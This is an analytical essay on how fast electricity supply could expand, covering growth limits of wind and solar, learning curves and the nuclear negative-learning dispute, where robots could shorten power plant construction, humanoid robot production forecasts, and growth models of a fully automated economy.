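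In *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (2021), Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues fitted S-curves to wind and solar growth in the 60 largest electricity markets, which account for 95% of the world's electricity. Where growth had stopped accelerating, the median peak rate was 0.8% of a country's total electricity supply a year for onshore wind and 0.6% for solar. Half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C needed solar to add more than 1.4% of world supply a year, over twice the national median, and a quarter needed more than 3.3%.

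Wilson's team compared how long a technology takes to spread over several decades or a century, whereas Cherp's team compared the fastest stretch of growth. A scenario can therefore be slow by the first measure and fast by the second.

Cherp's team found that countries that adopted wind and solar later did not expand them faster, although the team had expected them to because they could buy better and cheaper equipment. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, they explain that less favourable economic and political conditions probably cancelled out this advantage. In Chalmers' *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change*, Cherp concluded that "there may be natural limits" to how fast wind and solar can expand.

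### Solar power against the limits

Solar output grew by an average of 27% a year over the past decade, almost exactly the rate Kramer and Haigh gave for the exponential phase. But after solar passed 1% of the world's final energy use around 2022, its annual increases kept getting larger instead of levelling off into linear growth. Output rose by 330 TWh in 2023, 479 TWh in 2024 and 636 TWh in 2025.

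The table sets solar's recent growth beside the peaks that Cherp's team found and the French reactor programme.

| Yearly addition | Share of total electricity supply |
|---|---|
| Solar, median country | 0.6% |
| Solar, Japan | 1.1% |
| Wind, United Kingdom | 1.5% |
| Solar, Chile | 1.8% |
| Wind, Ireland | 2.6% |
| Solar, world, average of 2023–2025 | 1.6% |
| Solar, world, 2025 | 2.0% |
| Solar, China, 2025 | 3.3% |
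| Nuclear, France, average of the 1980s | about 8% |

In 2021, Japan had the highest peak solar growth of any large country, and Chile had the highest of all. The world has since exceeded both peaks in at least one year, and China added three times Japan's share. The comparison somewhat favors the recent figures, because the earlier peaks come from fitted curves, which smooth out exceptional years. Even so, the world's three-year average is well above Japan's peak. The French figure also shows that the limits Cherp proposed do not apply to electricity supply in general.

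Other parts of the pattern have held. Growth in most countries stopped accelerating at a low share of supply, and China's solar construction fell by half just after its record year. No large country has sustained the 3.3% a year that the fastest scenarios required worldwide.

Jakhmola's team, which includes Cherp, has since revised the S-curve approach. They found that after the first peak many countries keep growing at a fairly steady pace, with new "pulses" when governments change subsidies or market rules. When a single S-curve is fitted to this growth, the pause between two pulses looks like the approach to the ceiling. The team therefore simulated 13,000 worlds, each with 150 countries that followed S-curves with one or two pulses, and trained a machine-learning model on them to predict global growth from incomplete national records. Given only data up to 2015, the model predicted a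 solar share of 4.8% in 2023, much closer to the actual 5.3% than the simple curves' predictions.

In the model's central projection, solar supplies 12.3% of the world's electricity in 2030 and 20.8% in 2050. The 2030 figure already looks low. Solar's share rose by 1.8 percentage points in 2025, to 8.7%, and at that pace would reach nearly 18% in 2030. In the model, a share that high has only about a 5% chance. The slump in China makes slower growth likely, but the yearly gain would have to fall by more than half for solar to reach only 12.3%.

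For years, the IEA's scenarios also underestimated solar growth. They mostly projected the effects of existing policies, so they left out the later policies that drove much of the growth. Climate models' solar projections were also too low. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) compared about 570 projections from 13 such models, and several put solar capacity in 2040 below what already exists today.

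Exponential growth cannot continue for long either. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at present growth rates solar and wind would provide all the world's useful energy by about 2036. This limit again comes from the size of the market, so growth would reach it later if energy demand rose quickly.

### Wright's law

In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of aircraft fell as factories made more of them. In its general form, Wright's law is

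cost of a unit = cost of the first unit × (total number made)^(−a)

The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production, and it equals 1 − 2^(−a). At a learning rate of 20%, a product that costs $100 after the first thousand units costs $80 after two thousand and $64 after four thousand.

Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the cost of solar panels has fallen by 12% a year since 1990. Suppose that cumulative production grows by 30% a year, close to the recent growth in solar capacity. Then

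a = −ln 0.88 ÷ ln 1.30 = 0.49

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−0.49) = 29%

If production grew by 40% a year, the same fall in cost would imply a learning rate of 23%, which is closer to most published estimates. The learning rate depends on the period as well as the technology.

Solar panels cost $256 a watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). The cost fell by a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation. Panels now cost around 10 cents a watt, partly because of the present glut. Over the same decades, the cost of American nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled, while coal now costs about what it did in 1890.

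Farmer and Lafond also tested whether such trends last. They took cost records for 53 technologies, extended the trend from the earlier years of each, and compared the forecasts with the later costs. Some trends broke, but not often enough to make the forecasts useless, and the typical size of the errors was predictable.

The effect of very fast growth on costs depends on why costs fall. Under Wright's law, production lowers costs, so a crash programme would bring cheap panels sooner. Under a generalised Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year however much anyone builds. If the world multiplied its cumulative solar production by eight in three years, those three doublings would cut the cost by 64% under Wright's law with a learning rate of 29%, compared with 32% under Moore's law at a steady 12% a year.

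Past data can hardly distinguish Wright's law from a simple time trend, because production has usually grown exponentially while costs fell exponentially. The Second World War is a better test, since governments ordered weapons for reasons unrelated to their falling cost. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of that period which found that higher demand lowered prices, but that a time trend predicted costs about as well as Wright's law. A crash programme would probably achieve some of the savings that Wright's law predicts, but counting on all of them would be risky.

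### The dispute over negative learning

Grubler concluded in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010) that costs rose as EDF built more reactors, which he called negative learning. This happened even though France seemed to have ideal conditions for learning, with one customer, one main reactor maker and long series of similar reactors. The table gives his best estimates for each series, as listed in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler 2012).

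| Series | Reactors | Capacity of each | Cost per kilowatt (1998 francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 MW | 4,900 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 MW | 5,500 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 MW | 6,500 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 MW | 6,900 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 MW | 8,400 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,500 MW | 11,000–13,300 |

Grubler had no published costs for individual reactors, so he inferred them from EDF's total spending each year, the construction dates and a typical pattern of spending over a project. He blamed the cost increase mainly on design changes, as EDF moved to larger units and French engineers altered the American design. Stretched schedules after 1981 also contributed. He thought better safety features explained little of the increase.

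Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, checked Grubler's results against construction costs that the French Court of Auditors published that year. They found that costs had risen, but by less than Grubler thought. Larger reactors cost more, while building the same type repeatedly lowered its cost. The programme as a whole therefore showed negative learning even though there was ordinary learning within each series. This fits Grubler's explanation, which also attributed the rising costs to new designs.

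Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, argued that researchers had drawn conclusions about nuclear power from two countries. The earlier studies covered only 26% of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010. They collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and found that cost trends varied widely and that costs fell in South Korea. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that supports nuclear power.

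Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, criticised the original paper for choosing data selectively and ignoring problems with the French figures. They also objected to its use of overnight costs, which leave out interest during construction. If a builder spends money evenly and borrows at 8%, interest adds about 28% to the cost of a plant that takes six years to build and 68% to one that takes twelve. Overnight costs are still the better measure of whether builders are learning to use less labour and material, but they understate what delays cost the buyer.

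Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that their critics had confused learning curves with experience curves. A learning curve in the narrow sense tracks how performance changes as people repeat the same task. An experience curve tracks the cost of a whole industry's output, which also changes with wages, regulation and design. French costs can therefore rise along an experience curve even if crews get better at building each type.

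China is the strongest evidence that reactor costs need not rise. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He et al., 2025) reports that overnight costs in China had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly stable since. From the 1960s to the 2000s, costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France. In a later note, Liu and colleagues added that French auditors put the cost of the newest French reactor at over $10 a watt, more than twice the lower bound in the paper's original chart.

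Liu's team attribute much of the Chinese saving to domestic manufacturing. Some Chinese-made pumps, cranes and tubes cost half as much as imported ones. Stable regulation, cheap state loans and steady demand also helped. But replacing imports saves money only once, and costs have not kept falling even though China has built dozens more reactors. No country has yet achieved a learning rate close to solar's with reactors.

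### Why costs fall faster for panels

Solar manufacturers get far more practice than reactor builders. The world installed over a billion panels in 2025, whereas France built 58 reactors of this type in thirty years. A panel factory can test a change on one production line and learn within days whether to copy it to the others, but a reactor builder may wait six years to learn whether a change works. By the time the first reactors of the Messmer Plan produced electricity in March 1980, EDF had started building at least 35, so lessons from finished plants came too late for much of the programme.

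Work on site can become much cheaper if the parts and tasks stay the same, but small size alone is not enough. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the cost of factory-made wind turbines fell by 4% a year, while the other costs of building a wind farm did not fall. They suggest that turbines became harder to install as they grew larger, which cancelled out what crews had learned. Solar panels stayed about the same size, and the other costs of a solar farm, including installation, fell by 12% a year as panel costs also fell.

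Contracts also affect how much costs fall with experience. Grubler cites a study of American reactors in which costs fell less when the owner and the builder were separate companies and faced uncertain costs. American owners often paid builders whatever the work cost plus a fee, so builders had little reason to cut costs. EDF managed construction itself and kept what it learned.

Building in a hurry can undo these gains. If a construction workforce doubles every year, at least half of its members have less than a year's experience. Companies competing for the same welders or turbines also bid up wages and equipment prices, as is now happening with American gas plants. Builders may start work before the design is finished, then have to tear out completed work when the drawings change. If dozens of plants are under construction, one late change can affect them all.

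Slowing down can also raise costs, as the stretched French schedules show. Reactor builders have done best with a steady series of identical units. Very fast growth has so far done little to raise the cost of solar panels, probably because factories can train workers on a few repeated tasks and sites need few specialists.

### Demand ended most booms

The greatest weakness of all these growth studies is that they record how much people built, which may be much less than they could have built. Rising prices and queues of buyers suggest that factories and crews were the constraint, while falling prices and idle equipment suggest that demand was.

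Most of the great booms ended when demand or policy changed, and they left equipment idle, as happened with French reactors, American gas turbines after 2001 and Chinese solar panels in 2026. The ceiling of an S-curve fitted to any of these cases mostly reflects the market.

The present turbine shortage and the American equipment shortage of the Second World War are better evidence of industrial limits, because buyers wanted more than they could get.

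Past records can also be too optimistic a guide. They are the best results from many countries and decades, often achieved with unusual advantages such as EDF's control over French construction. Local opposition and crowded grids can hold back growth even when demand is high, so a country with eager buyers might still fail to match the French record.

Factories could have supplied more solar panels than were installed in the record year. By a rough estimate, a year's output from China's module factories at full capacity would add about 3.6% of world electricity supply, compared with the record of 2.0%. Installing the rest would have required more crews, grid connections and buyers, but not more panel factories.

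## Which steps of building a power plant automated labour could shorten

Robots could provide some of the crews needed to build power plants faster. Extra labour shortens a project only if it speeds up a step on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. It can speed up a step only if working hours determine how long that step takes.

### A solar farm step by step

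Most large solar farms take 12 to 18 months to build, according to the solar developer Arevon (2026). The 64 MW Warwick Solar Farm in Queensland took about two years from site preparation to the end of testing. The table uses dates from the University of Queensland's *Construction of the Warwick Solar Farm*.

| Step | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Site preparation and fencing | Mid-February to June 2019 | 4 |
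| Piling | Late March to mid-September 2019 | 5.5 |
| Installing panels | Mid-May to late October 2019 | 5.5 |
| Wiring panels together | Early July to mid-December 2019 | 5.5 |
| Building the switchyard | Mid-July 2019 to end of May 2020 | 10.5 |
| Connecting to the grid | Mid-May to early June 2020 | Under 1 |
| Testing | Mid-2020 to early 2021 | 6–8 |

Crews finished installing the panels seven months before the switchyard was ready. Even if robots had installed every panel in one day, the grid connection would not have come sooner. Testing then took at least another half year, part of it during the pandemic. Australian grid operators let a new solar farm raise its output in stages and check at each stage that it doesn't disturb the voltage. Some of these tests can only be done in strong sun.

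The 250 MW Goorambat East solar farm in Victoria shows the same pattern, although its builders tried out three kinds of robot. Its owner, Engie, expected first power at the end of October 2025 but full operation only in mid-2026, according to PV Tech's *AI-powered robot installers exceed targets at Engie’s 250MW solar project in Australia* (2025).

Similar projects take very different amounts of time to build. SynMax's *Solar Construction Trends* (2026) followed 125 American solar farms by satellite. The fastest large one, the 600 MW Hornet project in Texas, took about 14 months from bare ground to completion. A 100 MW farm in Utah stood idle for 252 days after crews cleared the land, then went from the first structure to completion in 49 days. Another 100 MW farm, Stoneridge in Texas, took 588 days for the same work, and satellite images showed major progress in only 23 weeks of the whole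 project.

Crews at Stoneridge evidently spent much of the time waiting or doing minor work. SynMax blames contractors, supply chains and management for such differences, and finds that tariffs and late panels added about 60 days to the typical American project in 2025. Using robots for construction would not have avoided the wait for panels. Procurement can also continue almost until construction ends. The developer Savion's schedule for a solar farm in Martin County, Kentucky, had engineering ending in May 2024, procurement on 5 September and construction on 16 September.

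Labour is also a modest part of the cost. In *Documenting 15 Years of Reductions in U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System Costs*, Ramasamy, Zuboy and colleagues (2025) put the cost of a large American solar farm in 2024 at $1.15 per watt. Labour accounted for $0.24 of that, or 21%, panels for $0.35, and frames, cables and similar equipment for $0.33.

### Gas plants and reactors

A combined-cycle gas plant takes longer to build than most solar farms. Turbomachinery Magazine reported that the builder of a 475 MW plant in Middletown, Ohio, received the go-ahead in October 2015 and planned to finish in the second quarter of 2018, about 31 months later. The most impressive record is from Egypt, where Siemens and two local contractors built three plants with a combined 14.4 GW in under 28 months, finishing in 2018.

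Reactors take the longest to build, about six years in the French programme and recently in China. One of the fastest large units, the sixth reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan, reached the grid in January 1996, 39 months after construction began. All these figures exclude the years of design, licensing and excavation before the first concrete is poured.

Site labour probably accounts for a fifth to a quarter of the cost of a gas plant, where turbines and boilers are the largest expense. In a Western reactor, by contrast, the main equipment usually makes up less than a third of the cost, and much of the rest pays for site work, engineering and supervision. Construction of the two newest reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, employed about 9,000 people at its peak.

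The table sorts the main steps by what determines their length.

| Limit | Solar farm | Gas plant | Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | Piling, panels, wiring | Foundations, pipes, cables | Reinforcing steel, pipes, cables |
| Scarce machines and parts | Transformers | Turbines, transformers | Heavy forgings, the largest cranes |
| Process times | Few, since driven piles need no concrete | Concrete curing, cleaning of steam pipes | Concrete curing, heat treatment, weld inspection |
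| Deliberate testing | Grid tests at rising output | Turbine tuning, trial runs | Pressure tests, hot tests, gradual rise to full power |

Chemistry and physics determine how long some steps take, so adding workers doesn't shorten them. Engineers usually specify the strength that concrete must reach after 28 days, although crews can often start on the next section within a few days. The thick foundation of a reactor heats up as the cement sets, and it can crack if it cools unevenly. Thick steel parts need slow heating and cooling after forging and again after welding. A pressure vessel can take two years or more to make, so buyers order it before construction starts.

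Inspectors often photograph welds with a radioactive source, and everyone else has to leave the area while they do it. Robots could keep working nearby, so inspections would no longer interrupt other work, but the welds would still have to be inspected.

Reactor testing is deliberately slow. Operators first heat the finished plant to working temperature without fuel, then load the fuel, start the chain reaction and raise the power in steps. At Vogtle's fourth unit, the hot tests began in March 2023 and commercial operation began in April 2024. Those 13 months included replacing a faulty pump, which is the kind of problem the tests are meant to find.

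### What round-the-clock labour would save

A robot crew could work about three times as many hours a week as a human crew on a single shift. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on automated industry, uses the same factor. The effect on a project is

new duration = labour-limited time ÷ 3 + process and delivery time + testing time

At Warwick, the critical path ran through the switchyard. Crews worked on the site for five months before starting the switchyard, which took 10.5 months. Connection and testing took about eight more. If working hours determined six of the switchyard's 10.5 months, and deliveries, curing concrete and other delays accounted for the rest, then tripling the labour would shorten the 11 months of site and switchyard work that depend on working hours to just under four. The project would take about 17 months instead of 24.

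The table applies the same method to all three plants and gives times in months. The totals, the Warwick dates and the reactor testing time come from actual projects or plans. The other figures are rough estimates.

| | Solar farm | Gas plant | Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-limited time | 11 | 20 | 48 |
| Process and delivery time | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Testing and connection | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| Total today | 24 | 31 | 72 |
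| Total with three times the labour | 17 | 18 | 40 |
| Total with unlimited labour | 13 | 11 | 24 |

The 40 months for a reactor is close to what human crews achieved at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, so well-managed robots could probably build one faster. But processes and tests would still take two years even with unlimited labour. In practice, the space inside a reactor building would limit the number of robots before construction time fell that far.

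Shortening the remaining time would require different designs or rules. For example, builders can replace poured concrete with prefabricated parts, and a regulator might accept shorter tests for the fiftieth identical reactor than for the first. The totals assume that the main equipment arrives on time, which buyers of large gas turbines cannot count on today.

### What robots have done on solar sites

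Solar farms provide the best field evidence, because the work consists of a few movements repeated thousands of times. At Goorambat East, a robot from the American company Luminous placed panels on their frames while people unboxed and fastened them. *Rise of the robots* (Hava, 2026) cites the company's Australian manager as saying that the robot and a crew of two installed about 450 panels a shift, while six people working by hand install 600 to 700.

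With Luminous's robot, each person installed about twice as many panels as a person in a manual crew, though the crew as a whole was slower. The company's own figure is 3.3 times, based on the 75 panels an hour it reached towards the end of the trial. Counting the technician Luminous sent with the robot as part of the crew reduces the gain to about 40%. The cost per watt was no lower than for manual work.

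The trial's average output was even lower, at fewer than 240 panels per working day, since it covered 5,000 panels in about a month. Training took some of that time, and rearranging badly placed pallets took two days. The engineers issued 27 software updates during the trial, so performance was still changing quickly.

The largest deployment is at Bellefield in California, where four robots from Maximo, a company that grew out of the power producer AES, finished installing 100 MW of panels in March 2026. Maximo says each robot places 400 to 500 panels a shift and crews install up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the manual rate (PV Tech, *‘You’re going to see a lot more of these’*, 2026). This implies a manual rate of a little over 12, which agrees with the Australian crews' 11 to 14 if their shifts last eight to ten hours. An earlier company figure in The Robot Report, 1,900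 panels a day for four robots, is consistent with the 400 to 500 per robot per shift.

Other claims fit the results less well. The law firm Hamilton Locke's *Reducing risk, boosting scale* repeats a claim that a robot from the Chinese company Leapting worked 25% faster than manual crews at Culcairn in New South Wales, but it also says the robot installed nearly 10,000 panels in ten weeks. That is about 200 per working day, less than a third of what six people install by hand, so the 25% figure can only apply to short periods or a much smaller crew.

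Pile driving shows a similar gap. Built Robotics said its machine could drive 300 piles a day with two people, compared with 100 for a conventional team, according to pv magazine (2023). In *Built Robotics receives million-dollar funding for Australian robotics project*, Austrade, the Australian government's trade agency, hoped for even more, with piling time cut by 82% and labour costs by 88%.

Bouygues, the building contractor at Goorambat East, was less positive than the robots' makers. Its project director, Bastien Sauvet, told RenewEconomy's *Future of solar* that the machines from Built Robotics, Leapting and Luminous had reached "speeds comparable to manual teams after ramp-up". He also said the trials had identified challenges, but didn't name them. Bouygues's assessment is more reliable than the makers' figures because it wasn't selling the robots, though it helped run the trials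 and so had some interest in their success.

So far, robots roughly double what one person can install but don't finish a site faster. None of these results come from round-the-clock work, although ENR's *Blattner Picks Autonomous Pile Drivers From Built Robotics for Solar Projects* notes that the pile drivers could work 24 hours a day if needed. The robots could improve quickly. Luminous is aiming for 130 panels an hour and is working with manufacturers to replace nuts and bolts with fasteners that robots can handle.

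### Factory-built modules and automated paperwork

Builders can also move work from the site to a factory, where machines are easier to use. Charge Robotics, an American start-up, brings a small factory to the solar farm. Its assembly line joins panels, frames and fasteners into 40-foot sections weighing about 800 pounds, and a vehicle carries each section into place, according to MIT News. The company says this automates all the mechanical installation except driving the piles.

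Reactor builders have had mixed results with prefabricated sections. At Vogtle, large sections made in a Louisiana factory were supposed to speed up construction, but many arrived late or with defects and delayed it. Japanese builders used large prefabricated sections at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa with much more success. Prefabrication lets builders do steps in parallel that they would otherwise do in sequence, but it makes progress at the site depend on the factory.

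AI could save time before construction begins, when engineers write thousands of pages of safety analysis. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced that they would use AI to assemble the reports that reactor developers need for permits and licences. This was a plan with no measured time saving, and people still have to check the documents.

Regulators can also speed up without much automation. American regulators finished their safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, not the 27 first scheduled. Faster paperwork would matter most for reactors and long transmission lines such as SunZia.

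### One project or many at once

Builders add more capacity by spreading extra labour over many projects than by using it to finish each one faster. By the estimates above, a reactor builder with three times the labour could finish each reactor in 40 months instead of 72, and so complete 1.8 times as many reactors per year at one site. If it used the extra labour to build three reactors at once at the old pace, it could complete three times as many. Builders would choose speed for very urgent projects, but a country that wants the most power would spread its workers over more projects.

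Placing solar panels would take few specialised robots. The reference design in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Solar Photovoltaic System Cost Benchmarks* is a 100 MW solar farm with about 167,000 panels. A robot that places 450 panels a shift would need 371 shifts to place them all, so twenty robots working three shifts a day would finish in about six days. If each robot worked three shifts a day on 300 days a year, about 2,700 robots could place all the panels the world installed in 2025.

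But placing panels is only part of the job. American labour costs of $0.24 a watt come to $240 million per gigawatt. If a worker costs $60 an hour including overheads, that pays for 4 million hours, or about 2,000 people for a year. At that rate, installing the 647 GW of solar that the world added in 2025 would take 1.3 million people working for a year. About 430,000 general-purpose robots could do the same work if they were as fast as people and worked three times as many hours.

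### How soon enough robots could exist

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an Epoch AI report, that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but from a very small base. Most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing because the robots could do little useful work.

In one scenario in the report, robots suddenly become able to do most manual jobs and demand for them soars at the end of 2027. In the most comparable past emergencies, such as the production of American fighter planes in the Second World War, the annual growth factor of production became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. Applying that increase to humanoids for three years gives one estimate of their production, 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

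Counting parts gives a lower figure. Robot joints need precision gears called reducers, which turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A simple humanoid needs six of one type and four of another for its larger joints. Existing factories make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if every reducer goes to them. Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

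They call 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, and they say more than 15 million would need unusual luck. Bank of America expects only 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026), but its forecast is for the ordinary market.

The estimate of 5 to 15 million may be too high for construction robots, because it assumes simple hands, and more dexterous ones could triple the number of reducers per robot. Simple grippers are enough for warehouse work, but probably not for connecting cables inside a switchyard. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out robots that help build more robots and assumes that human managers and workers run the factories.

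Even at the low end, five million humanoids working around the clock could install about 7,500 GW of solar panels a year, nearly seven times what China's module factories can make. Fewer than 750,000 could install everything those factories could supply. The supply of turbine castings and the capacity of forging presses like the one France relied on would likewise limit what additional robots could build at gas or nuclear sites.

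Additional robots would then be more useful for building equipment factories than for building power plants, but those factories also take time to build. Denain and Rivière put the fastest realistic time for a new robot factory at six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months. A factory for 10,000-ton presses or single-crystal blades would probably take longer, because the machines it needs are also scarce.

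## How fast energy could grow in a fully automated economy

Under full automation, AI and robots would do all the production work people now do, including building power plants, equipment factories and more robots. A shortage of workers could no longer slow construction. Growth would depend on how fast machines can make more machines and how fast the energy system can expand to run them.

### Robots that build robots

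In Forethought's research note on automated industry, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect large gains in physical output even before capable robots are common. AI systems would watch manual workers through phone cameras and other sensors, advise them as they work, and plan the work of whole factories. By their estimate, this could double what each worker produces, and better-run firms could then triple that. Office workers who moved into manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Together these factors would multiply physical output by about ten, which Forethought thinks could happen within a few years.

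A gain of that size is much less plausible for electricity. A power station's output depends on its equipment, its fuel and the weather, so better guidance for its staff adds little. AI could help crews build new plants faster, but the plants would still need turbines, transformers and grid connections.

In the next stage, robots would replace human workers. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long automated industry would take to double the number of robots and similar machines. One method divides the value of American factories' buildings and equipment by the value the factories add each year. The ratio is about two, so the factories would need about two years to reproduce themselves. Running day and night would shorten this, and better management by AI might cut it by a further factor of two to four.

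The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people earning $40,000 a year each would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the robot population that fast would mean building new factories in weeks, at great expense. Adjusted for this expense and for savings on human engineers and managers, both methods give a doubling time of about a year. The latest doubling of the world's robots took six years.

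Growth would then accelerate, because robots that take half the effort to make can multiply twice as fast. Judging from how costs fell in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If it takes three, and the first doubling takes a year, then the first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and all later doublings together take another eighteen months. Growth would soon run into some other limit.

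Animal populations give some idea of the limit on how fast an automated economy could grow. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. But rats can multiply that fast only if plants have already captured the energy in their food, whereas an automated economy would have to build its own energy supply as it grew.

### An economy that reinvests everything

Damon Binder, a physicist at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series he posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026. He used American input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. Binder reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that Leontief's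 projection was off by only a couple of percentage points.

A single industry shows how the calculation works. Suppose that production uses up half of the industry's output as inputs, that replacing worn-out machines takes another tenth, and that the machines and buildings are worth one year's output. If the industry turns everything left over into new capacity, it grows at

growth rate = (1 − 0.5 − 0.1) ÷ 1 = 0.4 a year

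This is a continuous rate, like interest that compounds at every moment, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the rate, or 1.7 years. For 398 industries that supply each other, the equation becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of each industry. For each unit of output, A gives the inputs used up, D the replacement of worn-out capital, and K the capital the industry needs. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest rate g at which all the industries can grow together. The solution also gives the mix of industries that sustains this rate, in which construction would make up 20% of output and machinery 17%, compared with 5% and 1% in the United States now.

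The table shows Binder's results. Each row adds an assumption to those above it. The doubling times are for factories that run around the clock.

| Assumption | Growth rate, present hours | Growth rate, around the clock | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.61 | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing replace labour | 0.56 | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 12 months |
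| Construction and delivery take time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume nearly half of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 26 months |

The second row assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would lower the around-the-clock rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and raise the doubling time to 18 months. Binder understates his own result when he writes that such a rise would make no significant difference.

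Construction delays matter more the faster the economy could otherwise grow. If output takes L years to become working capital, the growth rate r satisfies

r = a × e^(−rL)

where a is the growth rate without the delay. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually. With a = 0.8, factories that take six months to build reduce growth only to 0.68 a year. If everything took six years to build, like a French reactor, growth would fall to 0.31 and the economy would double every 2.2 years.

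### Why electricity is slow to double at first

The United States produces too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and metal, to grow at these rates straight away. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder used 71 broader industries to calculate the fastest possible shift to the mix of production these rates require. He kept consumption and net exports at their present levels and assumed a planner would direct everything else towards growth.

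Machinery and metal output double within months. Utilities, which include gas and water supply as well as electricity, are the slowest of the industries that matter for growth, because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. The table shows how many years utilities take to reach two, four and eight times their present output.

| | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
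| Robots at cost, present hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots at cost, around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| The same, with half-year delays and half of output saved | 4.3 | 6.6 | |

Binder concludes that, with plausible delays and saving, the first doubling takes roughly four to five years, or growth of 15 to 19% a year. If people save only 30% of output and delays average a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

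Doubling American electricity output in four to five years would not break the percentage growth records set by countries that started small. South Korea's output grew by 15% a year in the 1970s, and Soviet output grew by 21% a year from 1928 to 1940. But American plants generate about 500 average GW, so this first doubling would mean adding 100 to 127 average GW a year, about twice what China's record solar and wind construction added in 2025. The second doubling would take only 2.3 years, with output growing by 35% a year. That would add about 440 average GW a year, more than four times the growth in world electricity demand in 2025.

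These results also cast doubt on Forethought's tenfold gain in physical output within a few years. Even if labour were free, American utilities would take four years to double their output at present hours, so physical output could grow that fast only if each unit took far less energy.

The speed of the shift depends little on how much people invest at first. In a simpler model, Binder assumes that investors put a fixed share of national income into an automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13%, roughly what Americans now spend on physical capital, and in about twelve years if they invest 0.1%. Converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, because people still use most of them and houses are poorly suited to manufacturing. A country with more heavy industry, such as China, could presumably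 make the shift faster than the United States.

### Old techniques in a new economy

Binder's model assumes that every industry keeps the production methods of 2017. Companies in an automated economy would choose different methods, because today's were adopted when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he estimates that removing offices, driver's cabs and other things that only human workers need would raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. Better management, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and more labour-intensive methods would raise it to between 1.28 and 1.41.

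Some of the best production methods may be old ones. A 1947 steel mill employed many more people than a modern mill but needed less machinery per ton, so it would suit an economy with cheap robots. When Binder let industries choose among American methods from five years, the growth rate rose as high as 1.84 a year. His central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

The gain from removing offices is the most certain of these, and he acknowledges that the others rest on rough estimates. He also expects less from better management than Forethought does. The top 10% of plants in a typical industry produce at least 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, but he attributes only about a third of the variation between plants to things AI could improve. Prices, locations and measurement errors account for much of the rest. Forethought's estimate of a threefold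 gain from better-run firms is therefore probably too high.

These faster methods would still rely on fossil fuels. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them at that rate would do enormous damage to the climate.

### Energy payback as a limit

An energy system that powers its own expansion cannot grow faster than its energy payback time allows. Suppose a system produces power P and has a payback time of T years. Building additional plants that produce ΔP takes energy equal to ΔP × T. If the system spends all its output on construction, then each year

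ΔP = P ÷ T

growth rate = ΔP ÷ P = 1 ÷ T

This is the maximum. A system that sends half its output to other users can grow only half as fast.

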